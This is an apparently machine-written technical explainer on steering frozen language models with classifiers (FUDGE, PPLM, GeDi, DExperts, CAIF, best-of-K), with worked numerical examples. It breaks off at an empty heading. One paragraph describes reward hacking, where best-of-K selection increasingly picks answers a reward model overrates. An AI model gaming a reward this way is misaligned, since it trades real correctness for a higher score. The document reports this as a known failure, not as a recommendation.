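# Controlled text generation by reweighting language model outputs with learned classifiers

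## How a classifier can steer a language model

Controlled text generation means making a language model produce text with a chosen property, such as a formal tone, a given topic or the absence of insults. Developers often do this by training the model further. Another family of methods leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a second, usually smaller model. This second model reads the unfinished text, predicts whether the finished text will have the property, and raises or lowers the probability of each candidate next word accordingly. The frozen language model is called the *base model* (papers also call it the reference model or reference policy). The second model is called the *guide*, and the chosen property is called the *attribute*.

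### Drawing text one token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands. At each step the model takes in the *prefix*, meaning the prompt together with the part of the answer written so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the draw falls on a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

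P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several common ways to adjust how the next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Temperature sampling divides all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, and a high temperature makes the draw more random. These methods depend only on how probable each token is, not on where the text is heading. But an attribute usually belongs to the text as a whole. For example, a sentence that opens with "You are a complete" may end in "professional" or "idiot".

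### The reweighting rule

Suppose we want only texts with the attribute, but otherwise want them in the proportions in which the base model would have written them. Let x be a candidate for the next token. The probability that x comes next *and* that the finished text has the attribute factors in two ways, which must agree:

P(x | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + x) = P(attribute | prefix) × P(x | prefix, attribute)

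Dividing both sides by P(attribute | prefix) gives Bayes' theorem for the next token. That divisor is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the results:

P(x | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(x | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + x)

The base model already supplies the first factor. For the other, Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on unfinished text.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

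| Token | Base probability | Classifier output | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column. Token C, the base model's least likely choice, is now the most likely. The sum is the probability of the attribute before a token is picked, because it averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If C is drawn, the sum at the next step should be 0.9. A learned classifier generally does not satisfy this consistency condition everywhere, as an exact one would.

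Because of that consistency, applying the one-token rule at every step gives each whole text the correct probability given the attribute. Each step multiplies the base probability by P(attribute | prefix + x) / P(attribute | prefix), and the numerator at one step cancels the denominator at the next. The product of these factors is therefore the last numerator divided by the first denominator. The last numerator is 1 if the finished text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, so with an exact classifier every finished text would have the attribute.

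In practice, programs work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. They add the logarithm of the classifier's output to each logit and apply the softmax as usual. Many methods first multiply this logarithm by a factor called the *guidance strength*. A strength of 2 squares the classifier's outputs, which changes the new probabilities in the example to 0.02, 0.31 and 0.67. Yang and Klein point out that such a factor departs from Bayes' theorem, and they left it out.

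The classifier is the hard part of this method. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the exact value of P(attribute | prefix + x) as a sum over every possible continuation, each weighted by its probability under the base model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions left to fill, that sum has about 10⁹⁴ terms, so the classifier nearly always has to approximate it.

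### From attributes to rewards

Many goals come in degrees. One answer may be more helpful than another without either being simply "helpful". A *reward* is a number given to a finished answer, either by a rule or by a *reward model*, which is a model trained, usually on human preferences between answers, to predict which answer people prefer. To cover such goals, one can give every finished text a non-negative weight w and ask for texts in proportion to base probability times weight:

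target(text) ∝ base(text) × w(text)

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) both start from this target. A weight of zero rules a text out, and a weight of 2 multiplies a text's original probability by twice the factor that a weight of 1 does.

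To sample from the target one token at a time, we need the total probability that it gives to all texts beginning with a certain prefix. Each such text contributes base(prefix) × base(completion | prefix) × w(whole text). The factor base(prefix) is common to all of them, and what remains is the average weight of the completions that the base model would write from that prefix. Call this average V(prefix). The next-token probability is the ratio of two such totals, one for the prefix with x added and one for the prefix without it:

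target(x | prefix) = base(x | prefix) × V(prefix + x) / V(prefix)

V is the exact guide. It depends only on how the base model would continue the text, even though the steered model will write the continuation. The weights already account for the later steering.

Conditioning on an attribute is the special case where w is 1 for texts that have the attribute and 0 for the rest. The average weight is then the share of completions with the attribute, which is P(attribute | prefix), and the formula becomes Bayes' theorem again. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse word get probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities.

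For a reward, the usual weight is exp(reward/η), where η is a positive constant that some papers write as β. One extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by 2.7 at η = 1 and by 7.4 at η = 0.5, so a smaller η steers more strongly. The exact guide is the average of exp(reward/η) over the base model's completions. Its logarithm times η is the *soft value*, which is on the same scale as the reward. To steer, a program adds the soft value divided by η to each token's log-probability. Averaging the rewards before exponentiating gives a different guide, a fault that *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds in earlier methods.

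### Staying close to the base model

The exponential follows from a trade-off. People usually want a model that earns a high reward but still writes much as it did before. If reward were all that mattered, the best possible model would write the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that even a perfect reward would not prevent it.

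The standard measure of the distance moved is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the average, over texts drawn from the steered model, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the steered model to its probability under the base model. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the steered model gives more probability to texts that are unlikely under the base model. In the three-token example, the KL divergence of the new next-token probabilities from the old ones is 0.34, and 0.75 at guidance strength 2.

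If the objective is expected reward minus η times the KL divergence between the steered and original models, it can be rewritten as a constant minus η times the KL divergence between the steered model and the target with weights exp(reward/η). The objective is therefore highest when the steered model equals that target, as Korbak and colleagues showed.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a fraction p of a language model's answers pass a test, redrawing until one passes gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the model's original distribution is log(1/p). Exact steering towards a yes-or-no attribute produces the same distribution, so the divergence is larger for rarer attributes, however good the classifier is. At p = 0.38 the divergence is 0.97, of which the token in the table contributes 0.34 and later tokens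 contribute the rest.

Researchers compare methods by varying the guidance strength and plotting reward against KL divergence from the base model; the better method gets more reward at the same KL. They use KL because they expect a model close to the base model to keep most of its abilities. Some evidence from fine-tuning supports this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, determined how much a fine-tuned model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and cases where a larger KL did not bring more forgetting. Both results concern models whose weights changed, so they apply to steering only by analogy. Steering leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and switching off the guide restores its original behavior exactly.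 Low KL is best read as a rough sign that the text is still normal for the base model.

Many experiments, especially the earlier ones, report *perplexity* as a measure of fluency. A separate language model scores the text, and the perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 40 means that the text was about as hard for the scoring model to predict as a series of draws from 40 equally likely tokens. Lower values count as more fluent, but perplexity actually measures how predictable the text is. In Yang and Klein's poetry test, Shakespeare's own lines averaged 334 and the unsteered base model's averaged 44. In their topic test, a fine-tuned model that often repeated itself scored 25, better than the base model's 37.

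### The alternatives: fine-tuning and best-of-K

Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and decoding-time steering as two ways to approximate the same distribution. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, while steering changes how the sampling works. A fine-tuned model takes less compute to run because it doesn't need a guide at every token. But each new attribute requires training the large model again, and Weng and colleagues note that the changes can harm its fluency and diversity. A guide can be much smaller than the model it steers. Zhou and colleagues used one with 1 billion parameters on a base model with 70 billion. A guide can sometimes also work with a different base model without retraining, as Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*.

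The simplest alternative is *best-of-K*, or best-of-N, which samples K full answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, or about 2.9 for K = 50. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had used it as the exact value. For example, if the base model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence is at most log 2, about 0.69, for any K.

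Best-of-K scores only finished texts, so it avoids the hardest part of guided decoding, which is judging unfinished ones. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that it also works with commercial models that return answers without token probabilities. Token-level steering needs those probabilities. However, Best-of-K can waste many samples. If one answer in a million has the attribute, finding one takes a million draws on average. Rohatgi and colleagues describe cases where the target makes no single token more than twice as likely as the base model does, yet makes some whole answers of H tokens 2ᴴ times as likely. Rejecting whole answers then takes exponentially many tries, while an exact guide needs only a modest correction at each token.

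Learned guides achieve part of that saving. To get longer replies, Mudgal and colleagues used a guide to choose among 6 short continuations at a time, which roughly matched best-of-K with K = 50. But none of their guided methods matched best-of-K when the goal was helpful and harmless replies.

Both approaches are vulnerable to errors in the reward model, and a guide trained on that model inherits them. On grade-school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that as K increased, the reward model's score for the selected answer rose steadily, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. This is called *reward hacking*, or overoptimisation, and it happens because choosing from more answers finds more of those that the reward model overrates. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) find that best-of-K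 remains vulnerable to reward hacking even when success is measured by how often its answers win pairwise comparisons.

### Where the training texts come from

A guide is trained on finished texts with known labels or rewards. Each text is cut off at various points, and the guide learns to predict the final label or reward from each prefix. With enough data, its prediction approaches the average among training texts that share the prefix, so what it means depends on who wrote those texts.

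Existing text, such as sentences that people have marked as formal or informal, is easy to get and often well labelled. A guide trained on this text learns how its writers tend to finish a given opening. The exact guide depends on how the base model would finish that opening, which can be different.

Training the guide on samples from the base model removes that mismatch. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, the predictions of a guide trained with the FUDGE method approach the base model's true expected reward if the base model wrote the training answers. However, in the example above, the steered model picks token C 2.4 times as often as the base model does. A text that takes ten such steps is over 5,000 times as likely under steering, so the training samples may include almost nothing like the prefixes the guide will have to score.

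Those prefixes come from samples of the steered model, but the labels depend on which model finishes the text. Zhou and colleagues let the steered model write up to a random point and the base model complete the answer, so the labels still describe the base model's completions. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the steered model write the whole answer, so the labels describe the steered model's completions and the guide learns to predict a different quantity. Both methods train the guide *online*, in rounds that each use new text generated with the current guide. Training on a dataset fixed in advance, whether people or the base model wrote it, is *offline*.

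Papers often blur the distinction between training a classifier on the base model's samples and training it on other text. For FUDGE, Yang and Klein trained their poetry and topic classifiers on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, the base model in both experiments. They trained their formality classifier on an existing collection of labelled sentences, none of which came from the translation model it steered. Liu and colleagues, for instance, present FUDGE as a method trained on base-model samples, which is accurate for the poetry and topic experiments but not for the formality one.

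## FUDGE: a classifier trained on unfinished text

FUDGE stands for Future Discriminators for Generation. When Yang and Klein introduced it, developers already had two ways to steer a frozen language model. Weighted decoding raises or lowers the scores of particular words, while PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. Both methods optimise only the next token.

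### Weighted decoding and PPLM

Weighted decoding scores each candidate word with hand-written features. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used it in a poetry program that ranks each possible next word w by

score(w) = log P(w | words so far) + c₁f₁(w) + c₂f₂(w) + …

Each f measures a property of the word, such as its length or whether it appears on a list of curse words. Each c is a weight, and users can set most of the weights with sliders. For words that the user asks to include, f is 1 and c is 5, which has the same effect as multiplying the word's probability by e⁵, or about 148.

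See, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a chatbot in *What makes a good conversation?* They note that it can control only attributes that can be defined word by word. To get more questions, for example, they raised the scores of question marks and words such as "how" and "what". High weights led to replies like "What???????", and negative weights suppressed harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

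*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients instead. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, stores vectors for every token it has processed and uses them to compute the next token. For each new token, PPLM estimates the probability of the attribute with a small attribute model, which is either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. It then uses the gradient to shift the stored vectors in 3 to 10 small steps toward a higher probability of the attribute. A KL penalty keeps the altered next-token probabilities near the original ones. The language model recomputes its probabilities from the shifted vectors, and PPLM mixes them with the original probabilities and draws a token.

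In a test with seven topics, human raters judged 11.1% of the base model's texts to be on topic, compared with 46.9% of the texts generated with the gradient steps. Generating several steered texts and keeping the best raised this to 51.7%. In a separate comparison, weighted decoding reached 35.7% and the full PPLM method 47.8%. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting the activations works better than reweighting the output probabilities. FUDGE also reweights the output probabilities, so its results help test that conclusion.

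### Training and generation

FUDGE builds its classifier's training data from finished texts, each with a yes-or-no label. Every prefix of a text becomes a separate training example with the whole text's label. The formal sentence "You have to consider both sides" yields the examples "You", "You have", "You have to" and so on, all labelled formal. If the data also contain "You have to be kidding me lol", the same first three prefixes also appear with the label informal.

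The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If 70 of 100 training sentences that begin "You have to" are formal, an output of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss for that prefix. The output therefore estimates the probability that the finished sentence will be formal, even when the words so far are neither formal nor informal.

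To generate a token, FUDGE takes the 200 most likely next tokens under the base model and appends each one to the prefix. The classifier scores each extended prefix. FUDGE then reweights the candidates with these scores and picks the next token from among them. FUDGE needs no gradients and no access to the base model's internals, but the classifier and the base model must divide text into the same tokens.

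One of the poems shows the effect of forecasting. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the program could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

*DIRECTOR*, a 2022 paper on a rival method, describes FUDGE's need to run a classifier for every candidate token as inefficient. Even with only 200 candidates per step, an 80-token text requires 16,000 scores. However, Yang and Klein limited the computation by using small classifiers, mostly LSTMs, which are networks that read text one token at a time and update a running state. On their hardware, FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

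### Poetry and topics

For the poetry test, Yang and Klein took the first line of the closing couplet in each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The program had to write a second line in iambic pentameter (ten syllables that alternate between unstressed and stressed). The line also had to rhyme with the first and end a sentence. A rule-based checker decided whether it met all three conditions.

FUDGE trained one predictor for each of the three conditions, using passages cut from 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium. The rhyme predictor also took in the required sound and the number of syllables left. During generation, FUDGE added the logarithms of the predictors' outputs, which assumes that the conditions are independent given the prefix. The training texts contained almost no correct couplets, so the predictors had to learn the conditions separately, and their outputs were combined only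 during generation.

For the topic test, the program continued 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on", on each of seven topics. A list of words defined each topic. The guide predicted whether a given word would appear in the rest of the text, and the program combined its predictions for all N words on the list by adding

(4/N) × [log P(word 1 will appear) + … + log P(word N will appear)]

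to each candidate's logit. The factor 4/N reflects the idea that a text on a topic needs only a few of the listed words. If the program picked four words at random and required all of them, this would be the average amount to add.

Yang and Klein measured success using a second list of words, closely related to those on the first, that the program did not have. The topic scores below are the average number of different words from this second list in an 80-token text, so 0.59 does not mean that 59% of the texts succeeded. The grammar scores come from a separate classifier and run from 0 to 1.

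| Method | Couplets: share correct | Couplets: grammar | Topics: related words per text | Topics: grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Weighted decoding | not tested | not tested | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Shakespeare's own second lines scored 0.45 on the couplet test. The checker rejected loose rhymes such as "one" and "alone", and about a fifth of the lines contained words missing from its pronouncing dictionary. PPLM's predictors for meter and rhyme were very poor, so its score of zero may have little to do with its gradient steps or its focus on the next token. The predictors take their input from the top layer of the base model, and Yang and Klein suspect that this layer does not hold information about meter and rhyme in an easily usable form.

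The topic test is a better comparison of the two methods. FUDGE's lead over PPLM on the word count was modest (p = 0.04), but the difference was larger with human raters, who marked 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic and 45% of PPLM's. They rated the two about equally fluent. Yang and Klein ran PPLM without its option of generating several texts and keeping the best. That option had added only about five percentage points in Dathathri and colleagues' topic test, so it probably would not have closed the gap.

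Weighted decoding did poorly in a different way. Raters marked 49% of its texts as on topic but rated its average fluency at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE. The texts often just repeated words from the topic list. In a trial on a fantasy topic, raising the bonus for listed words from 4 to 8 increased their average number per text from 0.57 to 1.90, but reduced the number of distinct three-word sequences per word from 0.86 to 0.12.

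FUDGE only reweights output probabilities, yet it beat PPLM at controlling topic. This weakens the conclusion that reweighting is inferior to changing activations. Weighted decoding's poor results seem to come from scoring each word by itself.

### Formal translation

In the third experiment, Yang and Klein steered a Spanish–English translation model towards formal English. The Spanish sentences came from transcripts of casual conversations. The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with reference translations. The references were fluent rewrites of the original, casual English translations.

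FUDGE raised BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96 and average formality, measured by another classifier, from 0.45 to 0.51. When the translation model had first been fine-tuned on the conversations, adding FUDGE hardly changed BLEU (22.03 to 22.18) but still raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48. Another system, which translated first and then rewrote the English in a formal style, reached a formality of 0.96 but a BLEU of only 7.87 because it often lost the meaning.

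The gains in formality may be partly superficial. The guide and the classifier that measured formality were both trained on the corpus introduced in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018). Rao and Tetreault collected informal sentences from the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them formally. On a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), the rewrites averaged only 0.12, up from −1.06 for the originals. In a sample of rewrites, 46% changed capitalization and 40% changed punctuation.

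Yang and Klein observe that FUDGE, too, often just corrects punctuation or capitalisation. They trained the guiding classifier on the corpus's music and entertainment section, and the classifier that measures formality on its family and relationships section. The two therefore share no training sentences, but both could still learn to associate the same small edits with formality.

### Whose continuations the classifier predicts

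A more basic difference is that the formality classifier learned from human-written text, while the couplet and topic predictors learned from text generated by GPT-2. This matters because the reweighting rule is exact only if the classifier predicts how *the base model* would finish the text.

Suppose a base model trained on chat messages has written "That is", and the next word can only be "excellent" or "great". In a corpus of human-written sentences, 90% of those that begin "That is excellent" are formal, compared with 40% of those that begin "That is great". The base model uses "excellent" mostly in jokes and often adds "lol", so only 30% of its sentences that begin "That is excellent" are formal, compared with 60% of those that begin "That is great".

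| Next word | Base probability | Formal in the corpus | Formal from the base model | Steered with corpus classifier | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| excellent | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Although the corpus classifier is perfectly accurate about the corpus, it steers the base model away from formal sentences. Without steering, 48% of the base model's sentences would be formal. If the program uses the corpus classifier for this one word and lets the base model finish alone, the share falls to 42%. With the correct probabilities, it would rise to 52.5%.

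A mismatch can arise even if people and the base model write the same kinds of formal and informal sentences, because the proportions can differ. Half of the sentences in the formality corpus are formal, because each informal sentence has a formal rewrite. If only one in ten of the base model's sentences is formal and nothing else differs, the odds that a sentence will be formal are nine times lower than in the corpus after every prefix. When the corpus classifier scores two candidate tokens 0.9 and 0.5, the correct scores are then 0.5 and 0.1. The first token should get five times the second's weight, but the classifier gives it only 1.8 times as much, so the steering is too weak.

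Another limitation of the translation experiment was that the classifier scored the English prefix without the Spanish sentence as input. Yang and Klein assumed that formality does not depend on the meaning of the source, but the Spanish strongly affects how the base model will continue the prefix. The same English opening may lead to a plain statement or a string of hesitations, depending on what the speaker said.

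*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) points out that FUDGE's token probabilities and its classifier's outputs come from different distributions. Its own method, NADO, uses the human-labelled corpus only to train a formality classifier for complete sentences. The base model generates sentences, the classifier labels them, and the guide learns to predict each sentence's label from every prefix. The guide therefore learns from how the base model tends to continue its own prefixes. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) makes a similar point about guides built from small language models, which researchers train on labelled datasets but could train on the model's own outputs instead.

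With the same base translation model, Meng and colleagues obtained BLEU scores of 20.8 to 21.0, about three points above FUDGE, and formality scores of 0.52 to 0.54. They attribute the improvement to matching the guide's training distribution to the base model's. That is plausible, but NADO's guide also had two advantages that FUDGE's lacked. It takes the Spanish sentence as input, and it was trained on translations of 10,000 sentences from the same conversation dataset. The result supports training on the base model's samples but doesn't show how much of the three-point BLEU gain comes from that alone.

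Meng and colleagues also worked out how errors in the guide affect the final text. If the guide's estimate is always within a factor δ of the true probability, the KL divergence from the exact target distribution to the steered one is less than (2L + 2) × log δ for a text of L tokens. With errors of up to 10% and 30 tokens, this limit is about 5.9. If the guide is also consistent, meaning that its score for a prefix equals the average of its scores after the next token, the limit falls to 2 × log δ for any length, or 0.19 with the same 10% errors. They therefore added a penalty for inconsistent predictions to the training loss.

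Training on the base model's own samples is difficult when few of them have the attribute. In one experiment, texts had to include a set of given keywords, and the base model alone covered only 8.5% of them. Meng and colleagues therefore used a partly trained guide to steer the base model while it wrote the training texts. They weighted each text by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the steered model, so that the guide's predictions would still describe the base model's completions. With the final guide, keyword coverage reached 96.1%. This training method resembles later online methods, though the steered model that writes the training texts need not be updated in each round.

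Yang and Klein note that developers can replace FUDGE's base model with a larger one that uses the same tokens, but the need for matching distributions limits this advantage. The program will still run, but the classifier's predictions will be about the old model's continuations. How much this matters depends on how differently the two models continue the same prefixes.

### Limits and later comparisons

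Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE cannot guarantee that every output has the desired attribute. The classifier only approximates the true probability, and a token that makes failure certain may still get a score above zero. Considering only 200 candidates is another approximation. If the base model ranks a suitable word 201st, the classifier never scores it, so the program cannot choose it.

In the topic test, success scores were 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61 with 100, 200 and 400 candidates, so the cut-off seems to have reduced success only slightly. It may matter more when the attribute requires words to which the base model gives low probability. In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2022) used the same cut-off to generate news articles in which each sentence had a set role, such as background or evaluation. They warn that it may limit the classifier's influence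 on word choice.

Stronger steering also makes the text less fluent. When Yang and Klein replaced the 4 in the topic formula with 8, the success score rose from 0.59 to 0.76, but perplexity rose from 40.7 to 56.5 and the grammar score fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

Researchers still use FUDGE as a baseline, often in altered form. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) adds an adjustable guidance strength, which the original lacked. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also adds one, using strengths from 1 to 9 in a test on avoiding toxic text, and reports that only its own method always stayed within the toxicity limits. It trains its FUDGE classifier on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments labelled for toxicity, so the baseline has the same kind of mismatch as the original formality experiment. *AgentCTG* (2025) compares against FUDGE on toxicity and sentiment.

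The guide that Liu and colleagues call FUDGE differs more from the original because it predicts a numerical reward instead of a yes-or-no attribute and learns from the base model's samples. Using this guide to choose among short continuations raised the average reward for summaries from 3.2 to 4.05, compared with 4.3 for their own method, which retrains the guide on steered text. In conversations, GPT-4 chose the FUDGE-guided answers over the base model's 64.85% of the time, compared with 77.52% for their method. When they steered by reweighting probabilities instead, the reward for FUDGE's summaries began to fall once the KL divergence from the base model exceeded 0.4. Training on the base model's samples avoids the mismatch that comes from training on human text, but those samples contain few of the unusual prefixes that strong steering produces.

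## GeDi and DExperts: small language models used as classifiers

FUDGE runs its classifier once for every candidate token, so scoring a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 50,000 runs per step. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) cuts this to two runs by using a small language model as the classifier. Each run outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and two sets of these probabilities are enough to classify all the candidates.

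### GeDi: two passes for the whole vocabulary

GeDi, short for generative discriminator, uses a *class-conditional language model*, which Krause and colleagues train on labelled texts with the label at the start of each one. Given the label "positive" and half a film review, the model predicts how a positive review would continue.

A class-conditional model can generate text by itself, but it tends to imitate its training data. When a model trained on film reviews continued the openings of book chapters, human raters found that 61% of the results resembled film reviews. GeDi generates text with a larger base model and uses the class-conditional model only as a classifier, which reduced that share to below 5%.

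At each step the guide reads the prefix twice, once with the wanted label c and once with the unwanted label c̄. Each pass gives a probability for every possible next token x. The program multiplies this by the stored probabilities of the earlier tokens to get the probability of the whole text so far under each label. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

P(c | prefix + x) = P(prefix + x | c) / [P(prefix + x | c) + P(prefix + x | c̄)]

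FUDGE's classifier estimates the same quantity. GeDi then reweights the base model's probabilities with a guidance strength ω:

new P(x | prefix) ∝ base(x | prefix) × P(c | prefix + x)^ω

The division cancels what the two classes share. After "The party was", a film-review model may give "cinematic" a similarly high probability under both labels. The class probability then stays near one half, and the word gets no special boost.

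On long texts, the formula gives class probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. If each of the first 50 tokens is 1.2 times as likely under the wanted label, the prefix is about 9,100 times as likely. A neutral next word then has a class probability of 0.9999, and a word that is six times as likely under the unwanted label still has 0.9993. Krause and colleagues therefore replace the probability of the whole text under each label with its t-th root, where t is the number of tokens. The two class probabilities become 0.545 and 0.536. These are no longer true probabilities, and they differ so little that ω has to be large. At ω = 30, the value used for sentiment and for detoxifying GPT-2, the weighting favors the neutral word over the other word by a factor of 1.6.

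GeDi also removes some candidate tokens. It ranks the tokens by class probability and keeps the top ones until their reweighted probabilities add up to a set share, which was 20% in the toxicity experiments. In one test, a separate classifier judged 8% of the outputs toxic with both reweighting and filtering, 13% with reweighting alone and 24% with filtering alone. When a small LSTM classifier replaced the guiding language model, the figure with both steps was 18%. This suggests that the very small guides that reduce FUDGE's computation may also limit how well it works.

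With a guide of 345 million parameters and a base model of 1.5 billion, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the base model alone and 3.1 for PPLM. The guide can also generalize to labels missing from its training data. Krause and colleagues trained one to classify whether a news text matched a topic word placed before it. A guide trained on this task without any sports articles still raised the share of texts about sports from 6% to 62%, presumably because the underlying language model had already learned the word. In the same test for world news, the share rose only from 22% to 30%.

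### DExperts: adding the difference between two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, leave out the class probability. They fine-tune one small language model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text without it. The program then computes

new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

This is equivalent to multiplying each token's base probability by (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α. Before the addition, DExperts discards all but the base model's most likely tokens, so the small models cannot bring back words that have a very low probability under the base model.

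Suppose that the prefix is "The party was", that only three words can follow it, and that the prefix is equally likely in positive and negative text. The GeDi columns leave out the length correction and the filter.

| Next word | Base | Positive model | Negative model | Ratio | DExperts, α = 1 | GeDi class probability | GeDi, ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
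| loud | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| awful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

For "great", the difference in logits is log 6, or about 1.8. DExperts multiplies 0.3 by 6, multiplies the probability of each other word by that word's own ratio, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Both methods use the ratio r in the fifth column, but GeDi also uses the corresponding ratio R for the prefix. Its class probability is Rr / (1 + Rr). When the prefix looks strongly negative, this probability is close to Rr, and because R is the same for every candidate, GeDi gives nearly the same result as DExperts. At R = 1/100 its new probabilities would be 0.76, 0.22 and 0.01. When the prefix already looks strongly positive, every candidate has a class probability near 1 and GeDi steers very little. At R = 100 its new probabilities would be 0.30, 0.50 and 0.19, almost the base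 probabilities, whereas DExperts steers equally strongly for any R.

A perfectly trained pair of experts at α = 1 multiplies the base probability by the *odds* of the attribute, p / (1 − p), whereas the exact rule multiplies it by the probability p. The difference is largest for attributes that most texts already have. Suppose 99% of the texts that continue with one token are non-toxic, and 90% of those that continue with another. The exact rule favours the first token by a factor of 1.1. DExperts favours it by a factor of 11 at α = 1, and of 121 at α = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues chose for toxicity. DExperts therefore moves further from the base model than it needs to if the only aim is to exclude toxic texts.

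Odds do have an advantage when the attribute is more or less common in the corpus than in the base model's output. In the earlier formality example, a corpus classifier scored two tokens 0.9 and 0.5 when the correct scores were 0.5 and 0.1. The first token's odds are nine times the second's under both sets of scores, so the proportions in the corpus don't affect DExperts. The correct factor is 5, so DExperts' factor of 9 is too strong, while the classifier's factor of 1.8 was too weak.

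The mismatch between human and base-model continuations remains, because both methods train their guides offline on text that people wrote.

### CAIF: ready-made classifiers on a few candidates

Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022) returned to ordinary classifiers in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*. Their method, CAIF, can use almost any published text classifier without further training. They found about 10,000 classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but only 23 conditional language models.

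To reduce computation, CAIF scores only the base model's 100 most likely tokens, reweights them and samples from the top 20. It can also skip steps where the base model predicts the next token with fairly high confidence, since these tokens tend to matter less for the meaning. Steering only about half of the steps reduced toxicity almost as much as steering all of them. A drawback is that many ready-made classifiers were trained on finished texts, not prefixes.

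CAIF also changes the weighting. If a classifier gives a toxicity probability q, the factor from Bayes' theorem is 1 − q, but CAIF uses q to the power of −5. For two tokens with toxicity probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the exact factors are nearly equal (0.999 and 0.99), while CAIF's factor is 100,000 times larger for the first token than for the second. Sitdikov and colleagues found that negative powers of q gave less toxic text at lower perplexity than positive powers of 1 − q. However, this weighting favours the least toxic texts rather than approximately preserving the proportions in which the base model produces non-toxic texts.

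### Experiments on toxicity and sentiment

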